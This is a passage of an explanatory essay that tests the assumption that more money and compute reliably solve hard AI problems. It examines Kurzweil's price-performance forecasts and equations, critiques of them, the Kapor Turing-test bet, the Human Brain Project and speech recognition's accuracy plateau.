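# Does more investment reliably solve hard AI problems? The evidence behind forecasts of machine intelligence

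## What the assumption says and how it can be tested

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence start from the growth of computing power. Forecasters estimate how much calculation a machine would need to match a human mind, often by counting the brain's cells and connections, and then extend the historical trend in computer speed until it reaches that figure. The year it does so becomes their forecast for human-level machine intelligence, which means roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do, though forecasters differ on the exact definition. This method relies on the resource assumption, the belief that people will solve a hard problem if they put enough money, computing power, data and research effort into it. Seven cases in which people put large resources into a hard problem, from chess programs to current language models, give some evidence on whether the belief is true.

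The best-known forecaster of this kind is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) he plotted the calculating speed that $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, for 49 machines from across the twentieth century. From 1910 to 1950 that speed took about three years to double. The doubling time then fell to two years for the period up to 1966, and to a single year by the time he wrote. Fortune describes him showing similar charts to an audience and telling them that doubling every year means multiplying by 1,000 in ten years.

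Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, replied to Kurzweil's prediction that superhuman AI would bring about a "singularity", a runaway acceleration of technology, by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out his reply as a chain of premises. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. Getting the software requires a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. Allen thought the detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045. If he is right, Kurzweil's plot shows when a given computing speed will become cheap, but not when anyone will know what program to run.

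In the same essay, Kurzweil calls brain-scale hardware a "necessary but not sufficient condition", and he expects researchers to get the software by scanning the brain and copying its design. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the same kind of growth that improves hardware will also solve the software problem. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) identify the same weakness in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. An expert might say that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain level, and use Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years) to estimate when that will happen. The claim that this level is enough for AI is still the expert's personal judgement.

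### The basic terms

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. A machine that performs 10^15 FLOP a second performs about 8.6 × 10^19 in a day, and a machine ten times slower performs the same number in ten days. Kurzweil's chart shows a different quantity, price-performance, the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys.

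In training, developers feed a system examples and adjust its internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors. Inference is the use of the system afterwards. Developers pay for training once per model, but someone pays for inference every time the system answers a question. A system that needs a week of calculation to solve a problem may therefore be a scientific success but useless to a customer.

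A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to score systems and measure progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction and fact-checking, notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. The best systems then score so close to the maximum that the test no longer tells them apart. The report adds that test questions have leaked into training data across widely used benchmarks. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a system can do the work the benchmark was meant to represent.

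Algorithmic progress means finding methods that get the same result with less compute. For example, finding a name in an alphabetical list of a million can take up to a million steps if you read from the top, but only about 20 if you repeatedly check the middle of the list and discard the half that can't contain the name. Algorithmic progress makes the resource assumption hard to test, because research effort is one of the resources. If every good idea is treated as something that salaries bought, no new idea could be evidence against the assumption.

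### Four readings of the assumption

A person who believes that enough investment will solve a problem may believe any of the following:

- *Improvement*: more resources bring some improvement.
- *Rate*: they bring it at a predictable rate.
- *Cost*: they reach the target at a cost that somebody can afford.
- *Date*: they reach the target by the forecast date.

Kurzweil's forecasts need the date reading, but much of the evidence that people offer for such forecasts supports only improvement, or improvement and rate. *Three Observations*, a February 2025 post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gives a modern version of the assumption. It says that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that money seems to buy "continuous and predictable gains". This is a claim about improvement and rate. Taken literally, it is sobering, because each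 further gain of the same size requires multiplying the resources by the same factor. Altman is comfortable with the cost because of a separate observation, that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months.

Older fields also show steady gains from multiplying inputs. Thompson, Ge and Manso studied chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). They attribute half or more of the improvement to computing power, a share that includes the algorithm changes needed to exploit it. But computing power in these fields had grown by between 38% and 145% a year since 1990, doubling about every two years at the lower rate and about every nine months at the higher. Falling chip prices offset part of the cost of this growth.

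An invented example shows how far apart the readings can come. Suppose that a company wants software that reads damaged handwritten records, and that archives will buy it once it reads 90 pages in 100 correctly. The first system costs $1 million to train and reads 40. Every tenfold increase in compute adds ten pages:

S = 40 + 10 × log₁₀(C)

Here S is the score and C is compute as a multiple of what the first system used. The engineers have checked the formula on systems of many sizes, and it has predicted every score correctly. (Researchers have fitted related formulas, called scaling laws, to the prediction errors of language models.) The price of compute halves every two years, nobody will spend more than $1 billion, and the company has promised the product in ten years.

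| Year | Score that $1 billion buys | Cost of a score of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | $100 billion |
| 6 | 79 | $12.5 billion |
| 10 | 85 | $3.1 billion |
| 14 | 91 | $0.8 billion |

In this example, more compute always helps at exactly the predicted rate, but in year ten a product good enough to sell still costs three times what anyone will pay. The company meets the buyers' budget a little over three years late if prices keep falling, and never meets it if they stop falling in year ten. An investor who looked only at the curve of scores against compute would have had no warning, because the curve doesn't show the buyers' budget or any dates.

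If a researcher finds a method in year eight that needs a tenth of the compute, the $1 billion spent in year ten buys a score of 95. The company then keeps its promise, but for a reason that was not in the forecast. A bad surprise is just as possible. The curve might flatten at 80, or the test pages might turn out to be cleaner than the ones in real archives.

### Grind and insight

How fast prices fall is a different sort of question from whether that researcher turns up in year eight. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, call this the difference between grind, "lots of hard work and money", and insight, "new unexpected ideas that will blow the field wide open". Some forecasters expect AI to come from grind, while others think it needs insight. In their later paper with ÓhÉigeartaigh, they define grind more carefully, as applying hard work and resources to a problem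 with confidence that these will be enough, and concede that the distinction is one of degree.

They hold that people forecast grind rather well. Project managers get regular feedback on how long work takes, and even video game makers, whose work is often creative, usually miss their deadlines by a tolerable margin. Their extreme example is Moore's law, where the efforts of many engineers average out to a fairly steady exponential. But they give too little weight to their own qualification that managers estimate well "as long as they're not directly involved in the project", since many of the people who forecast AI are building it.

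It is easier to predict when grind will be finished because it consists of many tasks, and late ones and early ones mostly cancel, provided that no common cause delays them all. Suppose a project has 100 separate tasks, each of which takes ten days on average with a standard deviation of five. The whole project should take 1,000 days with a standard deviation of only 50, or 5%. Now suppose that a problem depends on a single idea, and that somebody has a 5% chance of finding it in any given year. The average wait is 20 years, but there is about a one in ten chance that the idea comes within two years, and about a one in ten chance that it takes more than 45. More careful forecasting can't narrow that range, and real forecasts are even less certain because the forecaster doesn't know the yearly chance.

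Armstrong and Sotala illustrate insight with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann published in 1859 and that was still unproved when they wrote. Mathematicians seldom predict when such a problem will be solved. AI forecasters may have a harder task, because the hypothesis can at least be stated and lacks only a proof, while nobody can list the insights that AI still needs, if it needs any.

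A grind forecast is easier to produce, but that doesn't make it more accurate. It is credible only if the forecaster has shown that grind is enough. Armstrong and Sotala describe a family of predictions as "Moore's law hence AI", in which computers will match the brain on some measure and AI will follow. They classify these as pure grind arguments and observe that they often lack the step that would justify them, a demonstration that no new insight is needed.

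Kurzweil answers this by counting innovation as part of the trend. He says computer makers have replaced one hardware technology with another at least four times as the old one approached its limits, and exponential growth continued. If insights come often enough, and any of several will do, then their combined progress behaves like grind and one can predict its timing. This is a reasonable reading of the record for computer speed, since designers had many separate ways to make a machine faster. It applies to human-level intelligence only if there are many ways to achieve that too. Armstrong and Sotala allow that several different insights could each lead to AI, but they want good grounds for assuming it.

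### What to ask of each case

Five questions help to tell which reading a given case supports.

1. What did people forecast, and for when?
2. What did they spend?
3. What did they achieve?
4. Did they need a new method?
5. What did the result cost?

A forecast can be tested only if it is definite enough to be proved wrong. Armstrong and Sotala consider Kurzweil's forecast that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 definite enough as it stands. In that test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. Another author's forecast of an "Omega point" in 2040 can't be tested until a reader works out what would count as one. The tester then has to compare results with the original target, because it is tempting to substitute a benchmark that somebody did beat.

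A programme's spending includes its dead ends, so it differs from the cost of a result, which is what it takes to get that result again, including the inference compute for each use. Both figures can be hard to find. Thompson, Ge and Manso had enough data on actual costs for only two of their five fields, chess and Go.

The question about method is the most vulnerable to hindsight, because an idea that worked soon looks like the obvious next step. Armstrong and colleagues advise anyone judging an old prediction to set aside all knowledge of later events. Accordingly, a method counts as new here if the people who made the forecast did not have it and had no plan that would have produced it.

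Even careful answers can mislead, because investors prefer problems that already look soluble. Kurzweil's theory assumes that people put more resources into a process as it becomes more effective. Sarma and colleagues treat capital investment as a useful signal for forecasters because it reflects "informed bets" by people who stand to lose money. Both may be right, and both observations make it harder to infer that spending caused success. Imagine 20 problems, ten of them close to a solution. Investors who can tell the difference fund those ten, and eight get solved. Of the other ten, one does. The success rate is 80% for the funded problems and 10% for the rest, even if the promising ten would have gone just as well on a tenth of the money. The bias can also run the other way. Easy problems get solved on small budgets and attract no attention, so a very large budget is sometimes a sign that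 several smaller ones have already failed to solve the problem.

The other source of error is relying on famous examples. Kurzweil described the 49 machines on his chart as "famous", and a computer may become famous because it is unusually fast for its price. Armstrong and colleagues complain more broadly that forecasters who group examples into one trend rarely justify the grouping beyond saying that the examples seem alike. Chess, driverless cars and language models are also famous cases, and they can't provide a success rate because nobody has counted the obscure projects that would have to be included. But a single well-funded failure among such cases would refute the claim that resources always suffice, and the details of each case can show how money and compute helped or why they did not.

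## How Kurzweil and others derived their dates

Anyone can repeat the calculation behind Kurzweil's dates, because he published figures for the brain's computing speed and a formula for the speed that $1,000 buys in a given year. He relied on an argument about the progress of brain science to estimate when researchers will know what program to run.

### The brain and the price of matching it

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, assuming 100 billion neurons, an average of 1,000 connections per neuron, and 200 calculations a second per connection. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he used 10^16. The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), describes this as enough for a functional simulation, which reproduces what each region of the brain does without copying every cell. A simulation that kept the important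 details of every neuron and connection would need 10^19 calculations a second (10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections × 10^2 transactions a second × 10^3 calculations per transaction). Kurzweil uses the 10^16 figure to date his milestones. For the whole human race, he multiplies it by ten billion brains to get 10^26.

For the price he fitted a formula to his chart of 49 machines:

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

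S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. For 1900, 3.4 is raised to the power 0, which gives 1, so the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5 and $1,000 buys one calculation every 28 hours. For 2000, the exponent is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, or 2.5 billion calculations a second. For 2023, 3.4 to the power 1.23 is 4.505. Multiplying by 6 gives 27.03, and subtracting 11 leaves an exponent of 16.03. The same steps give the values for the other years.

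| Year | Exponent | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Kurzweil's milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 16.03 | 1.1 × 10^16 | One brain for $1,000 |
| 2037 | 21.08 | 1.2 × 10^21 | One brain for one cent |
| 2049 | 26.16 | 1.4 × 10^26 | All human brains for $1,000 |

One cent is a hundred-thousandth of $1,000, so in 2037 it buys 1.2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The formula gives all three of his published dates. He was less exact when writing for a wider audience. In his Scientific American article *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he predicted that $1,000 of computing would match one human brain around 2020 and all human brains by 2055.

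Kurzweil correctly points out that an error in the brain estimate has little effect on the dates. If a brain needs 10^19 calculations a second, the curve reaches it in 2031, so a thousandfold error moves the date by less than nine years. The dates are much more sensitive to the growth rate, because the formula has the doubling time continually shrinking, from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000, 11 months in 2023 and 8 months in 2049. If the doubling time had stopped shrinking in 2000, the first milestone would slip only to 2026, but the last would slip from 2049 to 2066. With a doubling every two years from 2000 onwards, the two milestones would fall in 2044 and 2110.

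### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil explains the upward bend with what he calls the law of accelerating returns. An evolutionary process speeds up because it uses the methods from one stage to create the next. He applies this to both biology and technology. The feedback is easy to see in computing, where engineers use existing computers to design new ones.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* turns this into a small model, where V is computing power per unit of cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, t is time, and the c's are constants.

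V = c₁·W

dW/dt = c₂·V

The first equation makes computer performance proportional to knowledge (W), and the second makes the growth rate of knowledge proportional to computer performance. Substituting the first into the second gives dW/dt = c₁·c₂·W. Because knowledge then grows in proportion to its own size, it grows exponentially, as W = W₀·e^(c₁c₂t), with a constant doubling time. Kurzweil considers the first equation conservative because independent innovations multiply. For example, a circuit design and an algorithm that each double a computer's speed will together quadruple it.

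A constant doubling time would make his chart a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and it curved upwards. He therefore adds N, the resources that people deploy for computation, and has them grow exponentially too: N = c₃·e^(c₄t). The knowledge equation becomes

dW/dt = c₂·N·V = c₁·c₂·c₃·e^(c₄t)·W

The growth rate of knowledge now increases exponentially, doubling every time N doubles. The solution is the double exponential W = A·exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄)·e^(c₄t)), where A is a constant.

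This equation expresses the resource assumption. N·V is the total amount of calculation that society can pay for. Because c₂ is constant, each unit of calculation adds the same amount of knowledge, even after engineers have used up the easy discoveries. Doubling the resources therefore always doubles the new knowledge.

The double exponential depends on c₂ staying constant. If c₂ instead fell in inverse proportion to W, so that each advance made the next one harder, W would cancel out of the right-hand side and knowledge would grow only as fast as spending. If spending then stopped growing, knowledge would no longer grow exponentially at all. Data on research effort in the chip industry can test which version is closer to the truth.

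Kurzweil's own numbers give reason to doubt the model. The fitted curve has exactly the form of the model's solution, so we can read c₄ from it. The growth rate rises by a factor of 3.4 per century, which means resources grow by c₄, about 1.2% a year, and double every 57 years. But according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, which reconstructs the book's argument with page references, he expected annual spending on computation to rise from more than $10^11 to $10^12 by 2030, or nearly 10% a year. If spending grew at anything like that rate in the twentieth century, the model with constant c₂ should have produced a much sharper bend than the chart shows.

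Kurzweil also considered steeper equations. If dW/dt = W², knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date, which would be a singularity in the mathematical sense. He rejects this because matter and energy appear to be finite. He prefers dW/dt = W + W·ln W, where the extra term represents the growing value of a network as more people join it. The solution is again a double exponential, so growth is always finite and there is no particular year when it breaks from the earlier trend. He uses "singularity" to mean the period when progress becomes too fast for unenhanced people to follow.

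### A new technology for each exhausted one

Kurzweil's curve spans several kinds of hardware, none of which has to follow it for long. He uses the word "paradigm" for a method such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, and says that each paradigm follows an S-shaped path, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off as it reaches its limits. Engineers then switch to another. He counts five paradigms in his data: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits.

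Kurzweil expected the fifth paradigm, integrated circuits, to reach its limit by 2019, when the features of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. He chose three-dimensional circuits as the sixth and listed carbon nanotubes, optical computing, DNA computing and quantum computing as other candidates. His curve rises by more than 11 powers of ten between 2019 and 2049, compared with about 14 in the entire twentieth century. Nearly all of the rise after 2019 would have to come from technologies that were at best in laboratories when he wrote.

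Critics of exponential forecasts cite the rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil replies that technology draws on different resources: its own accumulated order, since each generation of tools helps to build the next, and the variety of ideas and market conditions around it. He thinks neither will run short this century. That is a reason to expect more inventions, but it doesn't establish how often they will come, and the forecast dates depend on that rate.

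### The software and the 2029 date

Kurzweil treats hardware as necessary but not sufficient. AI Impacts quotes a passage from his 2005 book in which he calls understanding the brain's software "even more critical." To reverse-engineer the brain, researchers could freeze one and image it one thin slice at a time, or improve the scanners that work from outside the skull. He thought that by 2030, robots the size of blood cells could travel through the capillaries and scan the brain from inside.

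The argument about timing again uses doublings. As AI Impacts summarise it, the resolution of brain-scanning tools doubles every year, the databases of scans and models double about as fast, and working models follow soon after the data. In Scientific American, Kurzweil attributes the improvement in resolution to massive computation, which he calls the main element in higher-resolution imaging. In the 2005 appendix, he says that formulas similar to those for computer power apply to knowledge of human intelligence. His answer to the software problem therefore reuses the assumption that knowledge grows in proportion to resources.

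Kurzweil's favourite precedent is the Human Genome Project. At the sequencing speeds available when it started, the project would have taken thousands of years, but capacity doubled every year and it finished on time. This is good evidence that scanning can speed up enormously, but weaker evidence about how quickly researchers will understand the scans.

Kurzweil concluded that both the hardware and the software would be ready by the end of the 2020s, but he did not derive the year 2029 from an equation. AI Impacts notes that he argues software is progressing fast but doesn't measure that progress in years or compare it with progress in hardware. The date also predates the book, and The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* traces it to *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, published in 1999. The price curve reaches the computing capacity of one human brain in 2023, so a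 2029 date leaves about six years for the software to catch up.

Besides brain scanning, Kurzweil's 2001 essay also described large neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples. He expected computers to read and understand documents by the 2010s, and thought people could then have them read all of the world's literature. Developers later built language models in a way closer to this than to brain scanning, although Kurzweil presented copying the brain as the more compelling plan.

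### Why the singularity comes in 2045

The later date is based on the computing power of the whole economy. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, $1,000 buys about 10^17 calculations a second in the early 2030s, and the world spends $10^12 a year on computation. That is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines perform 10^26 calculations a second, as many as all living human brains. Kurzweil thinks this expansion of intelligence is not yet profound enough to be the singularity, which he places in the mid-2040s. By then $1,000 buys 10^26 calculations a second, and the same annual spending buys 10^35, a billion times the capacity of humanity.

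AI Impacts can't find a reason why the disruption should wait for a factor of a billion. If the world spends $10^12 a year and prices follow Kurzweil's fitted curve, the year's new machines match humanity in about 2026. They exceed it a thousandfold in 2034, a millionfold in 2042 and a billionfold in 2049. So someone who accepts every number in the calculation could still put the singularity almost anywhere in a span of more than 20 years. The curve also reaches Kurzweil's own threshold about four years after his date of 2045.

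### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

The 2029 forecast has a definite test because Kurzweil bet on it. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil took the other side. The stakes in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) are $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

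Alan Turing did not specify how long the conversation should last or how expert the judges should be. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets rules much stricter than those of a casual chat. Three judges interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text message. Each interview lasts two hours, so a trial includes 24 hours of interviews, and a session has at least three trials. The judges must not know the human candidates, even by reputation, and no human participant may have machine or genetic enhancements. All candidates may make up their life stories.

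To pass the test, the computer has to meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. If two judges believed all four candidates were human but every judge ranked the computer last, it would fail on the second condition.

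Kurzweil wins the bet if a computer passes a Turing test before the end of 2029. A committee of three, with one member from each side and one from the middle ground, settles the detailed procedure. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman drew publicity for supposedly passing a Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found it lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims. Forecasters on the website Metaculus, answering Barnett's (2020) question about the bet, have given an 85% chance that an AI will pass.

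### Moravec, Good and Vinge

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar hardware forecast in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), but estimated the brain's capacity differently. He compared the retina, whose function researchers understood fairly well, with programs for robot vision. The retina detects edges and movement in about a million patches of an image, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 10^14 instructions a second. Moravec extended the trend in computer prices and concluded that cheap machines would have this capacity in the 2020s.

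Moravec's estimate for the brain is a hundredth of Kurzweil's, although he counted instructions and Kurzweil counted calculations, which are not quite the same unit. On Kurzweil's curve, that difference changes the date by only about six years. The two men's similar dates are therefore weak evidence for either estimate, since almost any estimate would have given a date within a decade or so of the others. Moravec also argued that AI programs had tended to perform better as researchers got faster machines, which gave him a reason to expect software to improve along with hardware.

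In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good had started from a different idea, an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more likely than not that people would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. But the explosion depends on whether a machine can become able to improve its own successors and whether each improvement makes the next one possible, not on a trend in computer prices.

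Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, took up Good's idea in a paper for a NASA-organised symposium in 1993. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years. He based this date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, so it depends on resources, unlike Good's explosion. Like Kurzweil, he therefore has to explain how better hardware would lead to a working mind, but only for the first superhuman system.

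Economists and forecasters still use similar reasoning. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might affect the economy, relates the compute used for training and inference to the fraction of tasks that AI can automate. It cites Moravec's 1976 work as an inspiration.

### What Kurzweil says now

Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In a Science Friday interview about the book, he said that a machine would probably pass the Turing test before 2029 but that he saw no reason to change the forecast. He also said he was "sticking with" 2045.

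He justified the dates a little differently, though. He described the growth in computing as an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph, with the same exponential step every year for 81 years, whereas the 2001 essay emphasizes that the line is not straight. He may have been speaking loosely, but the difference affects the later dates. The New Republic puts the gain at 20 quadrillion times in 80 years, an average doubling time of about 18 months. At that rate, getting from one brain per $1,000 to ten billion takes 49 years, compared with 26 under the double exponential.

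The role of brain science seems to have changed as well. In a passage on consciousness in the 2024 book, he writes that working out how detailed a brain emulation must be will be a major research project of the next two decades, which would take until the 2040s. He can hardly still be counting on a copied brain for 2029, and presumably expects the systems developers are already building to meet that date.

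In 2026 Kurzweil usually attached his 2029 date to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for human-level machine intelligence. At the HumanX conference in San Francisco that April, he conceded that the definition of AGI may be vague but said that it would certainly arrive by 2029 at the latest (이, 2026, *美 미래학자 커즈와일 “인류 영생” 재차 주장*). TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him as saying on a podcast that he had predicted in 1999 that AGI would arrive in 2029, and that he still expected it then. He added that systems in 2026 would resemble AGI without convincing people. This version of the forecast is harder to check than the one he bet on, because it has no agreed test.

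In his November comments in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Kurzweil described merging with machines as a way for humans to expand who they are, but he gave no dates. At HumanX, he said he was writing a book about the arrival of AGI, to be published in 2029.

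## The objection that hard problems need more than resources

Kurzweil's critics mostly accept that computers will get cheaper, but they object to the inference that cheap computing will lead to a machine that thinks. In *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blogger complains that Kurzweil seems to expect people to solve every future problem because they solved difficult ones in the past, but admits that this may be unfair to him. More careful critics identify something specific that money and computing power might not provide, though they disagree about what it is.

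### Allen, Greaves and the complexity brake

Paul Allen wrote his 2011 reply to Kurzweil with a colleague, Mark Greaves. They thought that none of the three ways to get the software (understanding the brain, copying one, or building an equivalent from scratch) would succeed by 2045:

1. Copying a brain also takes understanding, because a scan doesn't show how the parts behave.
2. Neither brain science nor AI research is progressing exponentially.
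3. So the software won't be ready by 2045.

Allen and Greaves's objection depends almost entirely on their claim about the pace of research, for which they give two reasons. The first is that discovery is irregular. In a passage quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, they describe "unpredictable flashes of insight" interrupting slow laboratory work. The second, which they call the complexity brake, is that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to take the next step. In Kurzweil's equations for the growth of knowledge, that would make c₂ shrink as W grows. But Allen and Greaves don't measure the brake. As AI Impacts comments, we can't tell whether progress will get there by a particular year just from knowing that it is slow and has far to go.

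Kurzweil replied within a week or so in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was mocking. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* quotes at length from the reply, including a comparison of Kurzweil's law to thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the behaviour of the whole gas is highly predictable. Kurzweil said that single research projects are likewise unpredictable, while the price-performance of computers follows a smooth path. Such averaging makes progress through steady work predictable, but it works poorly if the brain's software depends on a handful of insights.

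Kurzweil also denied that the brain is as complicated as Allen supposed. The brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections, but the genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information, so most of the wiring must repeat a limited number of patterns. This limits how long a description of the design has to be, but not how long people will need to find it. A ten-digit code, for example, is short, but someone guessing it faces ten billion possibilities. Kurzweil had earlier predicted that researchers would understand the brain's basic principles within two decades. The biologist PZ Myers (2010) objected in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* that he had given no reason for any date except exponential growth.

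Another reply is that builders don't need to understand what they are building. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, pointed out that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand. Machine learning is now a better example. Developers of a language model choose the network's structure and training procedure, but they don't write down the rules of grammar or a theory of thought. Training determines the values of billions of internal numbers, and researchers can explain only a little of what those numbers do. Yet the resulting systems translate, write software and solve difficult mathematics problems.

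So developers have got much further than Allen and Greaves expected by the third route, building an equivalent from scratch, with little help from brain science. Allen and Greaves's conclusion could still be true, since 2045 is some way off and this route may not produce a full equivalent. It would be false if, by 2045, a machine could do the full range of human intellectual work while neuroscientists still couldn't explain how people do it.

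### The Human Brain Project

Kurzweil's preferred route was through brain science, and Europe paid for a large attempt at something similar. The Human Brain Project ran from October 2013 to September 2023 and involved about 500 scientists. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, said it would be able to simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (2023). The grant proposal was more cautious. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) quotes the proposal's aim as building computing infrastructure for a worldwide effort "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain".

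The Human Brain Project received €607 million of a planned €1 billion. Scientific American attributes €406 million of this to the EU. Pipa and colleagues, an expert panel reporting to the European Commission, describe the full €607 million as EU funding, but the project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* describes it as including contributions from partners, which fits the €406 million figure.

Nobody in the project simulated a whole human brain. One of its detailed reconstructions, a map of part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, has about 5 million neurons. That is one twenty-thousandth of the brain's neurons if the total is 100 billion, as Kurzweil assumed. The researchers did produce a three-dimensional atlas with more than 200 maps of brain areas, and identified six previously unknown areas in the prefrontal cortex. They also built models of individual patients' brains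 to guide epilepsy surgery, an approach that a trial with 356 people in 11 French hospitals has been testing. Other scientists can use their data and software through a platform called EBRAINS.

The panel judged the project favorably. Pipa and colleagues report that it exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, especially those for the number of institutions that used EBRAINS or contributed to it. Those targets measure the use of a research tool, which can be heavy without anyone learning how the brain thinks. The panel also writes that the human brain is "still not fully understood". Some members of the project were less impressed. "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain," the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac told Nature, in an article that Scientific American reprinted.

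Part of the difficulty was compute. The panel notes that simulating large models cell by cell takes more compute than most researchers can get. But the scientists also disagreed about what to build. In 2014 the project's leaders cut much of the research on cognition, 18 laboratories left, and more than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest. A mediation committee then told the project to set concrete, achievable objectives and bring back cognitive research.

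Markram's ten-year forecast failed. That failure is weaker evidence against Kurzweil, who allowed two decades and said in his reply to Allen that he didn't propose to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding its functions. Kurzweil could add that the project got only about 60% of the planned money. However, the quarrel over objectives began in the project's first year, long before anyone knew how much of the money would arrive. A larger budget would presumably have bought more maps and bigger simulations, but it is harder to see how the scientists could have used it to learn which details of the brain matter.

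### Speech recognition and the plateau of 2001

Robert Fortner looked for evidence in a field with a long record of test scores, one in which Kurzweil himself had founded a company in 1982. Fortner (2010), in *Rest in Peas*, argued in effect:

1. Speech recognition programs choose the likeliest words from statistics, so faster computers and more text should keep improving them.
2. The largest available text collections grew from about a million words in the 1980s to a trillion in 2006.
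3. Accuracy on conversational speech nevertheless stopped at 80% in 2001, when people manage up to 98%.
4. So more data and computing power will not produce a machine that understands speech, and forecasts of AI that count on one are unsound.

Some speech researchers had made a similar case earlier. In *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (1997), Lippmann found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people, even on clear recordings of someone reading aloud. In *Speech recognition technology* (1995), Levinson criticised colleagues who expected small improvements to close a gap of about that size. He thought closing it would take "a revolution in our thinking" and more basic research.

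Two of the speech industry's replies to Fortner defend the usefulness of speech recognition, but he was writing about its accuracy. Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* compares him to someone who declares aeronautical engineering dead because airliners can't reach the moon, and Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn't Dead* points to the growing use of speech recognition on phones. Jeff Foley of the software company Nuance had a better answer, which kmaclean (2010) reposted on a speech recognition forum. Foley said that an error rate means nothing without a specified task. Programs that took dictation from one known speaker through a close microphone were far more than 80% accurate, while conversation among several people was a separate, harder problem.

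Fortner's flat line also rests on few measurements after 2002. He says that was the last year the US standards institute NIST tested conversational speech. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University checked again in 2006 and found no change, but by then the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had moved its money elsewhere. The years after the plateau therefore can't show what continued heavy spending would have achieved.

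Researchers ended the plateau soon after Fortner wrote. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words for every 100 spoken. Older systems used statistical formulas called Gaussian mixtures to judge which speech sound best matched each slice of a recording. The new systems instead used a deep neural network, which has many layers. In 2012, researchers from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM jointly compared the two methods, including on a standard test of telephone conversations. With 309 hours of training speech, the older method had an error rate of 23.6% and the neural network 16.1%. In 2016 a Microsoft team reported 5.9% on the same test, about the same as professional transcribers, although IBM put the human figure closer to 5% the next year.

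The 2012 comparison helps separate the causes. With the same training speech, the neural network made about a third fewer errors than the older method. But the older method improved nearly as much when it was trained on more than six times as much speech, reaching an error rate of 17.1% with 2,000 hours, so Fortner was wrong that extra data made no difference. Compute mattered too, because researchers had tried neural networks on speech since the 1980s but could train large ones in a reasonable time only once they had fast graphics processors and better training techniques. The later fall to about 6% came from larger networks, more data and combinations of several systems, and the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

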